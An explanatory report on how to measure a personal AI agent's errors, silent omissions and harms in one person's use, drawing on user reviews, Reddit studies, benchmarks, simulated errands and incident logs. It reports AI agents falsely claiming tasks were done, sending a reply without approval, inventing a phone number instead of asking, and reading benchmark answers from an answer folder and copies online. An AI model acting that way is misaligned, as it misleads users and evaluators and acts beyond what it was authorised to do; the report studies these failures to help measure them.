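# Measuring the reliability of a personal AI agent in one person's everyday use

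## Personal AI agents and the limits of users' reports

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person using that person's accounts, files and devices. If someone asks a chatbot about a late parcel, it explains how to complain to the courier, but an agent with access to that person's email can find the order number, write the complaint and send it. Most of what the public knows about how well these agents work comes from users' reviews, forum posts and survey responses. These reports are useful, but no one can calculate an error rate from them.

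OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a popular open-source example that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using it, reports that it can run commands on the operating system, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw is mostly a harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and checks around a model that make it an agent. The user picks the model, so two people who both say they use OpenClaw may be running quite different systems. The sensible thing to measure is therefore a deployment: one agent, with its settings and permissions, used by one person over a period.

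Users see less of this in the commercial products. OpenAI announced its "dots" on 29 September 2026 and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. A dot works from a computer and browser that OpenAI hosts in the cloud, and plugins can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The user sets goals and rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

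### One errand from request to outcome

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes a refund among its examples of everyday use. The user bought a television a few weeks ago, and the shop now sells it for $300 less. The dot detects the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

This takes a fairly long series of steps. Once the user has asked it to watch for savings, the agent must find the receipt in the user's email, match the exact model to the current listing, read the policy and its deadline, ask for approval, fill in the shop's form, watch for a reply, and tell the user the outcome.

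Some failures are easy to see. The agent may ask for approval to claim on the wrong television, or the shop may reply that the receipt does not match. The user is annoyed and fixes the problem. Other failures give the user no sign that anything went wrong. If the receipt went to a second email account that the agent cannot open, the agent never mentions the sale, and the user has no reason to think the price dropped. The agent might also misread a 30-day policy as a 14-day one and drop the matter. If the form fails to submit but the agent reports that it requested the refund, the user finds out only if they remember to check whether the money arrived.

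*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) cites a live red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues, in which researchers deliberately tried to make AI agents misbehave. OpenClaw agents in the study reported tasks as done when the state of the system showed otherwise. These were case studies, so they show that this failure happens but not how often.

### Error, silent omission, harm, baseline

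A count has to start from task opportunities, which are occasions when the agent should have either acted or held back, whether or not it noticed them. A list of what the agent did would leave out the television refund, which it never raised.

An error is a task opportunity whose outcome fails a standard written down beforehand. For example, the user asks for a dentist's appointment after four o'clock and the agent books one at two. A silent omission is an error in which the agent should have done or reported something, did not, and gave the user no sign of it. For example, the school emails about an early closing and the agent leaves the message out of its morning summary. Harm is a loss to the user or someone else caused by what the agent did or failed to do, graded by severity. A late fee on a bill the agent was supposed to pay is a minor harm. Errors often cause no harm, as when the user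 notices the two o'clock appointment and rebooks it.

The baseline is the same user's performance on comparable tasks without the agent. If a user pays one bill in ten late and the agent pays one in twenty late, the agent has halved the rate of late payment. But the user's angry post about a late bill would read the same whether or not the agent had improved on the baseline.

An n-of-1 trial is an experiment on one person in which two conditions alternate repeatedly, usually in random order. The design comes from medicine, where a patient might switch several times between a drug and a placebo to learn whether the drug helps that patient. Nobody appears to have published an n-of-1 trial that scores a general personal agent for errors, omissions and harms, so in late 2026 anyone curious about these products has to rely on users' reports.

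### A month with Instinct

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, reviewed a commercial agent called Instinct for the technology site Android Authority. The review is specific and candid. Bhatia had Instinct track flight prices, chase airlines for missing points, handle customer support, collect insurance quotes, shortlist hotels, build an interactive wedding invitation and summarise the inbox every morning. Instinct managed "most" of the complicated tasks surprisingly well. Once, it sent a reply to a PR representative without approval while Bhatia was still working on it.

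The review names about eight kinds of errand but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many tasks "most" refers to. Instinct sent one email too early, which is an error rate of 10% if it sent ten emails that month but 0.5% if it sent two hundred. Bhatia also told Instinct after the incident to ask permission every time, so by the end of the month it was working under different instructions from when it made the mistake.

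Bhatia liked the morning summary because it replaced going through the whole inbox by hand, but that is how a user would discover that the summary had left something out. Users check an agent's work less as the agent seems to get better. *How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026) lists among one week's successes an important contract that Caplan had overlooked and the agents surfaced. A user can count the contracts an agent surfaces but can't report one that they both overlook.

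It is also unclear what Bhatia would have managed alone. According to the review, Bhatia had a wedding coming up and was already failing to get to a lot of important emails, so even an agent that missed quite a few could be a large improvement. But Bhatia might have caught up at the weekend. The comparison is even harder for the wedding invitation, because none of the vendors Bhatia contacted could make it within budget. The likely alternative was a plainer invitation, so the agent probably saved no hours of work.

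Finally, Bhatia's review is subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. Someone who connected Instinct to Gmail, disliked it and disconnected it two days later probably did not write a review, and neither did someone for whom it works well but unremarkably. The direction of the distortion is hard to guess because both enthusiasts and people with a grievance write reviews.

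### Seventy-three thousand posts

Collecting accounts from many users with many setups helps with some of these problems, because the quirks of one reviewer's month average out. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model screened them for first-person accounts, which left 187,479. GPT-5 mini then labelled each one for what the writer cared about (21 values, such as autonomy or affordability), which part of the agent was at issue, whether the value was met, and what consequence the writer reported, if any. The main analysis covers the 73,093 posts that remained after these steps.

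Five values made up 71% of the posts. Autonomy and dependability led with about 20% each, followed by affordability, economical use of resources, and whether ordinary people could get the agent working. The model coded the value as met in 54.6% of posts. Among the 44,767 posts that reported a consequence, writers got what they cared about in 76% of those about time and 68% of those about whether the task got done, but in only 35% of those about running costs, 29% of those about the effort of supervising the agent, and 11% of those about exposure to risk. Ma and colleagues sorted the values into six groups, and supervision was mostly negative in every group.

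The 54.6% figure is a share of posts, not a success rate. The team had no stable author identifiers, so one person who posted thirty complaints could count as much as thirty people who each posted once. The posts came from early adopters in OpenClaw's first months, and nobody checked what their agents had actually done. OpenClaw completed 42% of the fixed errands in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, but that result neither supports nor contradicts the 54.6%.

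The model's labels are a smaller worry. Six people checked 400 posts and agreed with the model at least 90% of the time on each field. But they saw the model's labels first, and the team had used the same posts to refine the coding rules, so the error rate across the corpus could well be higher than this check suggests.

People do not remember their agents' failures in proportion to how often they happen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time an agent had failed to meet expectations, only 36 described a specific failure in how the agent had carried out its task, and all the answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure on the researchers' list. Participants then read short scenarios, each depicting one kind of failure, and at least one participant recognised each of the 23 kinds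 from experience. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it before reading the scenarios.

Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between how often people recalled a failure and how often they recognised it was −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between recognition and frequency on Reddit was 0.03. These figures are rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind and recognising a scenario is still self-report, but they suggest that posts are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen.

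Mittal and colleagues also found that participants expected the failures they rated as most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The study relied on participants' expectations and did not test whether people would notice the failures. If those expectations are roughly right, users are least likely to report the failures that matter most. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious than did people who had only imagined it, so familiarity seems to make users' reports milder. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and called the episode slightly serious.

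### Asking for a number

For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The survey covered AI tools at work, so it offers only indirect evidence about personal agents. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on how the question was worded.

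The gap between speed and value matters for household errands too. METR gives the example of someone who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week and the rest goes at the old pace, the speed gain comes to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

and the person is "3.9 times faster" thanks to a website that may be worth very little to them. Bhatia's wedding invitation has the same shape. Time saved on a task that the user would never have done is a poor measure of what the agent is worth.

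METR gives several reasons to doubt its survey results. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may hold unusual views on it. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew of its earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their own speed by 40 percentage points, but allows that its staff may be overcorrecting. Seven respondents claimed tenfold gains or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

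Consistency checks don't show whether the answers are accurate, because they only compare one perception with another. The respondents were also technical workers, who can at least look back at finished code and dated drafts, whereas few people have any record of how long they used to spend getting insurance quotes.

### What testimony is good for

Users' reports are still probably the best available way to find kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Mittal and colleagues built their list of 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts. They read 120 posts by hand, then searched a much larger sample with a language model, which added six kinds that the first reading had missed. One kind on the list is an agent that keeps running and spending long after it has stopped making progress. Eleven of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, but the team found no settled name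 for it in the research literature and only three papers on fixing it, none of them about an agent working on a user's behalf.

The OpenClaw posts describe many such problems. One user was "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day", meaning that the agent woke 48 times a day to check for tasks, and the user paid an expensive model's price for each check. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the requests for approval never appeared. A third warned that free models will "quietly ship you a stub and move on". A tester working from a specification could easily miss all three problems. Anyone starting an incident log for their own agent could take its first column headings from posts like these.

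Users' reports also show what people want from an agent, which task scoring cannot reveal. When Ma and colleagues read a sample of the posts closely, they found that users who praised OpenClaw's autonomy often described saving hours but seldom described a better result. An evaluation that graded only the finished work would miss both the time saved and the 48 heartbeats.

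## What benchmarks and field tests of agents measure

Researchers who test agents can avoid most of the problems with users' reports. They choose the tasks beforehand and check the results themselves, so they know how many attempts there were and how many failed. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring.

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks the agent completed. Suppose an agent that pays household bills succeeds on 90% of them. If it always fails on the water bill, the user can pay that one by hand and leave the rest to the agent, but if it fails on a different bill each month, the user has to check all of them.

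### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split reliability into four parts, based on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are. They measure the four parts with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

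The most useful of the consistency metrics for a household is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. If the agent completes a task 9 times in 10, the task's score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If it completes the task 5 times in 10, the score is 0, because success and failure are equally likely. If it fails every time, the score is 1, because the user can still predict the result.

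Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so the consistency scale is coarse. A single failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds half the time by chance will occasionally pass or fail all five, and would average 0.2 instead of 0. The preprint's formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. Readers spotted the mistake and the final paper corrects it, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low.

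The other consistency metrics compare runs by the mix of actions the agent took, the order of those actions, and the cost of each run. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when someone rewords the requests scores 0.9.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then calculated a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence c (from 0 to 1) and result y (1 for success, 0 for failure):

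P = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, an agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it completed and 0.81 on a task it failed. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so it completes about 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. Discrimination means that it is more confident about the tasks it completed than about the ones it failed. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check.

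The safety score is

S = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules and graded their severity, and the worst violation in each task counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three parts, because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score can also hide them, since one disaster in a hundred tasks gives 0.99, the same as four trivial slips in a hundred. Reporting the severity grades alongside the score would make that difference visible in a version adapted for a household.

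### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Neither benchmark closely resembles a personal agent's work, and in τ-bench the agent represents the airline rather than the customer.

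Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well but varied a lot in how they handled reworded requests. Calibration improved, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

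In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of these results, the best of the 15 agents has an overall reliability of 0.87 and the worst 0.69. The agent at 0.69 completed only 16.7% of its tasks. Its reliability score is much higher than its success rate partly because it fails the same tasks consistently, and partly because broken tools and reworded requests make little difference on tasks it would fail anyway.

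The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google break the scores down by benchmark:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
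| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 is the least reliable of the three models on GAIA and the most reliable on τ-bench. Someone choosing a model for their own agent would therefore have to decide whether their errands are more like GAIA's research questions or τ-bench's airline bookings.

The predictability scores also look better than they are. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model 0.844, but it would have scored 0.837 by reporting its average success rate, 79.5%, as its confidence after every task. GPT-5.5's ratings were somewhat informative, since it was more confident about a completed task than a failed one 72% of the time, but a user who checked only the low-confidence work would still miss many failures.

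### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent completes a task at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that it completes the task in all k runs. The similar names are easy to confuse. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds with probability p on each, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 5, pass@k is 0.99999 and pass^k is 0.59. With p = 0.5 and the same k, they are 0.97 and 0.03.

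Success in at least one attempt is the right measure when the user can look at several attempts and keep the best, as with five drafts of a wedding speech. A monthly bill has to be paid correctly every time, and an agent that does so with probability 0.9 has only a 28% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting success in all k runs, because average accuracy measures what a system can do but is weak evidence of whether it will perform dependably.

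Two agents with the same success rate can differ in consistency, depending on how their failures are spread. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of runs across ten bills. One has a 0.9 chance of success on every bill, so it will get about 59% of the bills right five times in a row. The other always pays nine of them and never pays the water bill, so it gets 90% right five times in a row. Outcome consistency is 0.64 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may still be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

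### Wajo's simulated errands

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* tests tasks much closer to a personal agent's daily work. Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, ran the study in September 2026. It simulated restaurants, shops, clinics and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and phone line, as well as friends and landlords who answer email. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers information.

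Some of the tasks are traps. In one kind, the user's wording suggests sending a message but doesn't authorise it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user has not approved. The agent should ask first, and the simulated user then says no. In another kind, something the user said in private could end up on a thread that other people read. Wajo paired every trap with a control that differs in one detail and makes acting correct. In the control for the draft, the user says yes and the agent has to send the message. An agent that never sent anything would therefore fail the controls, even though it would pass the traps.

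Wajo graded each run by checking the outcome, including what the restaurant had in its booking records, which emails had arrived and who could read them. It then checked the agent's log to see, for example, whether the agent had asked before paying. This method would catch an agent that falsely claims to have submitted a refund request.

Wajo used 104 errands to measure completion, along with 60 tasks with traps and 147 controls, and each system attempted every task three times. Fo completed 71% of its errand runs and OpenClaw 42%. The trust rate, which is the share of trap runs in which the agent did nothing the user had not agreed to, was 94% for Fo (10 violations in 172 runs) and 74% for OpenClaw (46 in 174). Fo scored 91% on the controls and OpenClaw 92%, so Fo's higher trust rate did not come from refusing to act.

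These results call for caution because Wajo tested its own product, on tasks it wrote, in a world it built. Its staff reread every violation the graders flagged, but they had not yet measured how well the model graders agreed with human ones. The two agents also had different tools. Fo has a list for tracking the user's open tasks and OpenClaw does not, and OpenClaw had to reach Google services through a command-line program. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from these differences. The 29-point difference in completion is therefore a comparison of the two products as supplied, and there is no way to tell how much of it comes from better judgement.

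Wajo's comparison of Fo with plain models is more informative because they all used the same tools. The company gave three models, GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. They completed 50% to 64% of the errands, with trust rates of 59% to 75%. Fo's harness with its guardrails switched off completed 70%, with a trust rate of 88%. Much of an agent's reliability therefore seems to come from the harness, and a bare model's score is a weak guide to the reliability of any product that uses it.

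Fo's caution made more work for the simulated user. On the controls, where the right answer to any question was yes, the user had to reply 0.42 times per run to Fo and between 0.06 and 0.19 times to the plain models. A simulated user does not get fed up with replying, but Ma and colleagues found that real users often complain about the effort of supervision. The simulated user was a language model, and 11% of its decisions were wrong. Wajo excluded the 32 runs in which a wrong answer changed the grade.

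None of the large commercial assistants took part. Wajo explains that the products closest to Fo run only inside their makers' own services, so outsiders cannot run them automatically on a set of test tasks. Users are best placed to collect data on those products.

### One long task under close observation

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do in practice. They can overstate it because developers can train agents for any task that is defined precisely enough to score automatically. They can understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. A Princeton University team found a cruder source of overstatement in its own GAIA tests. Agents could open a folder that contained the correct answers, and they also looked up answers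 on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before it published the final scores.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. Researchers watch an agent attempt one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and then read its logs closely. People may step in when something unrelated to the test gets in the way, provided they write down when and why. The team started CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly.

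For the first one, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it a Mac environment and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, fill in the forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because of the agent's own mistake, when it lost track of login details they had given it earlier.

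The logs showed problems that were not apparent from the successful outcome. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking, and the researchers found out only when they reviewed the logs. About $975 of the roughly $1,000 cost went on checking whether Apple had replied. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

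A single run like this can show that something is possible and uncover kinds of failure, such as the invented phone number, that a pass or fail score would miss. It is nearly useless for estimating how often an agent succeeds, because an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time could still produce a success like this one. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against using such runs to rank agents, since one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other.

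The conditions were also favourable, because the team held two dry runs beforehand and monitored progress every day. They told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the number. An n-of-1 trial would give the agent many tasks, so it could estimate a rate, which a single CRUX run can't do.

### Why none of these gives one person's error rate

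Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, describes the conditions of use, and rests on evidence gathered under those conditions. Wajo's result for Fo, which failed to complete 29% of its errands, is probably the closest thing to a published error rate for a personal agent. But a particular Fo user could not assume the same rate for their own errands.

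The first obstacle is the mix of tasks. Wajo deliberately built its errands around setbacks, such as a discount that appears only on the cart page or a vendor who never writes back. Suppose that Fo fails on 29% of errands like these and on 5% of easy ones. Someone whose errands are one-tenth hard would see a failure rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 29% = 7.4%

while someone whose errands are half hard would see 17%. The trust rate needs even more care because Wajo measured it only on traps. Fo broke the user's trust in 5.8% of trap runs. If one errand in fifty contains a trap of that kind, the rate is about one violation in 860 errands, and if one in five does, it is about one in 86. Nobody knows these proportions for any given person. They also change over time, because people stop handing over the jobs that their agent gets wrong.

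An agent's permissions affect which errors it can make. An agent that can read email but not send it could not have sent Bhatia's reply too early, though it would leave more work for the user. Wajo made sure that every fact a task required was somewhere the agent could find it. That is sensible in a benchmark, but it excludes failures like the missed television refund, where the receipt was in an email account the agent could not open. Restrictions can also cause omissions. Once someone from outside joined an email thread, Fo could no longer reach the user's task list from that thread, so it could not log or follow up a vendor's reply.

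The Princeton team repeated identical tasks, but a personal agent carries notes and habits from one week to the next, so it drifts away from the system that researchers tested. This memory can help, for instance when the agent remembers which dentist the user prefers, but it can also turn one mistake into many. If the agent saves an old address, every delivery goes to the wrong place until someone notices. These failures are not independent, so multiplying probabilities as in pᵏ gives the wrong answer. An agent can also forget things during a long task, as it did when it lost login details in the CRUX run.

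Results also depend on how the user asks. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.91 for robustness to rewording, meaning its accuracy fell from 62.8% to about 57% when the researchers paraphrased the questions. On τ-bench the paraphrases made no difference. Those paraphrases kept the full meaning of each request, but real users are less careful. Someone who writes "sort out the dentist thing" relies on the agent to work out which appointment they mean, and someone who answers its questions a day late may lose the appointment. Wajo's simulated user worked from an intent that Wajo had written down before the run, but most people don't write down what they want before they ask for it.

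Finally, the agent keeps changing. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy for that model, compared with 79.5% for GPT-5.5, so a user whose agent switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 might see far fewer errors. But on GAIA the Princeton team found GPT-5.5 no more reliable than its predecessor, and an update can worsen performance on some tasks while improving the average. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer hold. The user of an agent that runs on a company's servers may not know that it has changed.

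## Counting tasks, errors and harms in one person's use

Published failure rates transfer poorly from one person's errands to another's, so anyone who wants a rate for their own agent has to keep a record. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an unusually thorough one. Meiklejohn is building Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent, and logs "every notable agent failure" in a database. Writing software is very different from paying bills, but someone keeping a log of household tasks would run into most of the same problems.

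### Fifty-six incidents and no error rate

Two weeks of the log, from spring 2026, look like this:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 22 | 34 |
| False claims that something worked | 11 (50%) | 16 (47%) |
| High-severity incidents | 9 (41%) | 11 (32%) |

The log is good evidence of what kind of failure to expect. In both weeks, the agent's most common failure was claiming that something worked when it did not. These false claims stayed at about half of all incidents even though Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails during the two weeks.

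Without a count of tasks, the rise from 22 incidents in the first week to 34 in the second doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse. If the agent had 100 tasks in each week, incidents rose from 22 to 34 per 100 tasks. If it had 100 in the first week and 200 in the second, they fell from 22 to 17 per 100. The incident rate fell if the second week had over about 55% more tasks than the first (34/22 ≈ 1.55). High-severity incidents rose from 9 to 11, so their rate fell if the second week had over about 22% more tasks (11/9 ≈ 1.22). With 40% more tasks, the overall rate would have gone up while the high-severity rate went down.

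Meiklejohn's serious incidents rose by two from the week before, although the high-severity row shows their share falling from 41% to 32%. The share fell only because milder incidents grew faster, from 13 to 23, so the fall is not a sign of progress. The share would also fall if a user started writing down more trivial slips.

A log can also grow because its keeper has become more attentive or more fed up. Hospitals have long known this. According to Running Hospital's *More thoughts on having less* (2012), voluntary reports capture only a small part of medication errors, and a hospital with a high reported rate may well be the safer one because its staff report more. ECRI's *Why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance* reports that two medication-safety bodies advise never using error rates to compare organisations, because organisations define and detect errors differently.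 Error rates from two people's logs of their own agents shouldn't be compared either, unless both people use the same definitions and check equally hard.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports errors as a share of uses. Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day uses by its own staff and had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems. In 16 of them (1.8%) the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 41 (4.6%) it stated an unverified guess as fact. Meiklejohn's "about half" is a share of failures, so it is compatible with the 1.8% of uses found here. If Meiklejohn had used the agent 886 times that fortnight, the 27 false claims would come to 3% of uses.

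Even so, 1.8% is hard to interpret because Claude could flag only what was visible in a transcript, and a "use" can be almost any size. One use Anthropic describes ran to at least 482 turns.

### What counts as one task

Requests are easy to count because the chat history already lists them, but a single request can create many tasks. For example, "watch for savings" creates a new task opportunity whenever a shop cuts a price. A log of requests would contain only one entry for the whole year, even if the agent missed every price cut.

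For an agent that reads email, the message is usually a better unit. Suppose an agent summarises 60 emails every morning for 30 days. Of these 1,800 messages, 90 needed the user's attention, and the summaries left out six of the 90, each on a different day. The agent failed on 20% of summaries, 0.3% of messages, or 6.7% of messages that mattered. All three figures are correct, but the 6.7% is the one to keep, because the 0.3% would fall if the user received more junk mail. The other 1,710 messages are also task opportunities, because the agent should not have bothered the user with them, and they need a separate rate for how often it did.

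Scheduled jobs are the easiest tasks to count. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built around OpenClaw that ran about 40 of them, and documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something failed while every automatic check looked healthy. If each job ran once a day, that would be 40 × 56 = 2,240 runs, but Wu doesn't report the actual number, so we can't calculate a failure rate here either. The count has to come from the schedule, because a record of runs leaves out jobs that never start. One of Wu's daily jobs was written, tested and installed but never ran, because nobody had added the line that tells the computer to start it, and a record of runs would show no failures for that job.

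Repeated failures are the hardest to count. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a feature in Meiklejohn's app that should detect when a concert has begun, and that broke for the seventh time in thirteen days. Wu's agent once wrote notes into a file that OpenClaw reserves for its own control signals, and for the next 13 hours the user's messages got no reply. Wu counts this as one incident, but counting by message would give one failure for each message the user sent during that time.

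The simplest solution is to count every failed opportunity and give failures with the same cause a shared label. The user can then see how often the agent failed and how many causes there are to fix. The label also matters for the statistics, because seven failures from one fault are weaker evidence about the agent than seven unrelated ones.

Pan and colleagues compare this problem with road tests of self-driving cars in California, where companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Four manufacturers rank differently by raw count than by events per mile. For agents, the paper suggests task-hours or tool calls as possible equivalents of miles. Tool calls are a poor choice for a household because an agent that tries the same broken form thirty times makes thirty calls, and these repeated calls would lower its error rate.

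### Writing the standard first

A user who waits to see the result before deciding what counts as success tends to excuse mistakes that turn out well and blame the agent for bad luck. Suppose the agent books a hotel for £148 a night, within the £150 limit, but half an hour from the wedding. This is an error only if the user had written "within walking distance" beforehand. Otherwise the booking passes, and the user should add the distance rule for next time.

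A user can write a one-line standard for each type of errand in about a minute, which is more realistic than writing one for every errand. For a bill, it might be "right amount, right account, paid by the due date, and I am told if anything goes wrong". The line includes the due date because a late payment would otherwise meet the standard.

The standard should describe what the user needs rather than what the agent can easily report. Meiklejohn's agent redesigned the app's festival pages, and its test suite reported 543 passes and no failures. On the live site, a black rectangle filled the top of the page, and the cards on the index page did nothing when tapped. One of Wu's jobs sent its digest as usual, but the digest analyzed a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Error messages had leaked into the job's data, and the model had written a story around them.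 This job would meet the standard "digest delivered" but not "every item matches its source".

Pan and colleagues would also count an action the user did not authorise as a failure, even if it turned out well, and count it as a success when an agent stops to ask for information it needs to continue. Both rules suit a household, but Pan and colleagues would also fail a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning. That seems too demanding here, since the user would have to read the agent's reasoning on every errand.

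### Six kinds of error

No standard classification exists for personal agents. The following one is a proposal, and it covers most of what users complain about:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | The agent orders printer ink for a different printer |
| Unauthorised action | It sends a reply that the user is still editing |
| Omission | It leaves the school's early closing out of the morning summary |
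| False report of completion | It reports a refund request that the shop never received |
| Needless question | It asks which dentist to call, though the user has only ever had one |
| Late completion | It renews the parking permit the day after the old one expired |

One failure can need more than one label. If a form fails to submit and the agent reports success, that is both an omission and a false report. The user should record both but count the opportunity once, so the six totals may add up to more than the number of errors. False reports have their own row because they stop the user from checking.

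Needless questions are the hardest to judge. A question can fairly be counted as needless if the agent could have found the answer somewhere it was allowed to look, or already had the user's permission. Needless questions should also have their own rate, separate from errors. Otherwise an agent that asks ten needless questions a day but never makes a mistake could look as bad as one that pays ten wrong bills.

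### Grading the damage

The index from NCC MERP (2022), an American council on medication errors, is worth borrowing from. It runs from A to I. Category A is a circumstance that could cause an error. In B, an error occurred but did not reach the patient. In C and D, the error reached the patient without causing harm, although in D staff had to monitor the patient to confirm this or step in to prevent harm. Categories E to H cover increasing degrees of harm, and I is an error that may have contributed to a death.

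The medical categories are no use for a late parking permit, but the index keeps apart two things that a household log should also keep apart: whether the error took effect, and how much damage it did. For the damage, everyday anchors might look like this:

| Level | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loss | A receipt goes into the wrong folder and nobody needs it |
| 1 | The user can reverse it in a minute | A calendar entry on the wrong day, spotted that evening |
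| 2 | Costs the user money or real time | A $30 late fee |
| 3 | Costs another person something | A friend waits at a restaurant on the wrong night |
| 4 | Nobody can put it right | The only copy of the family photographs is gone |

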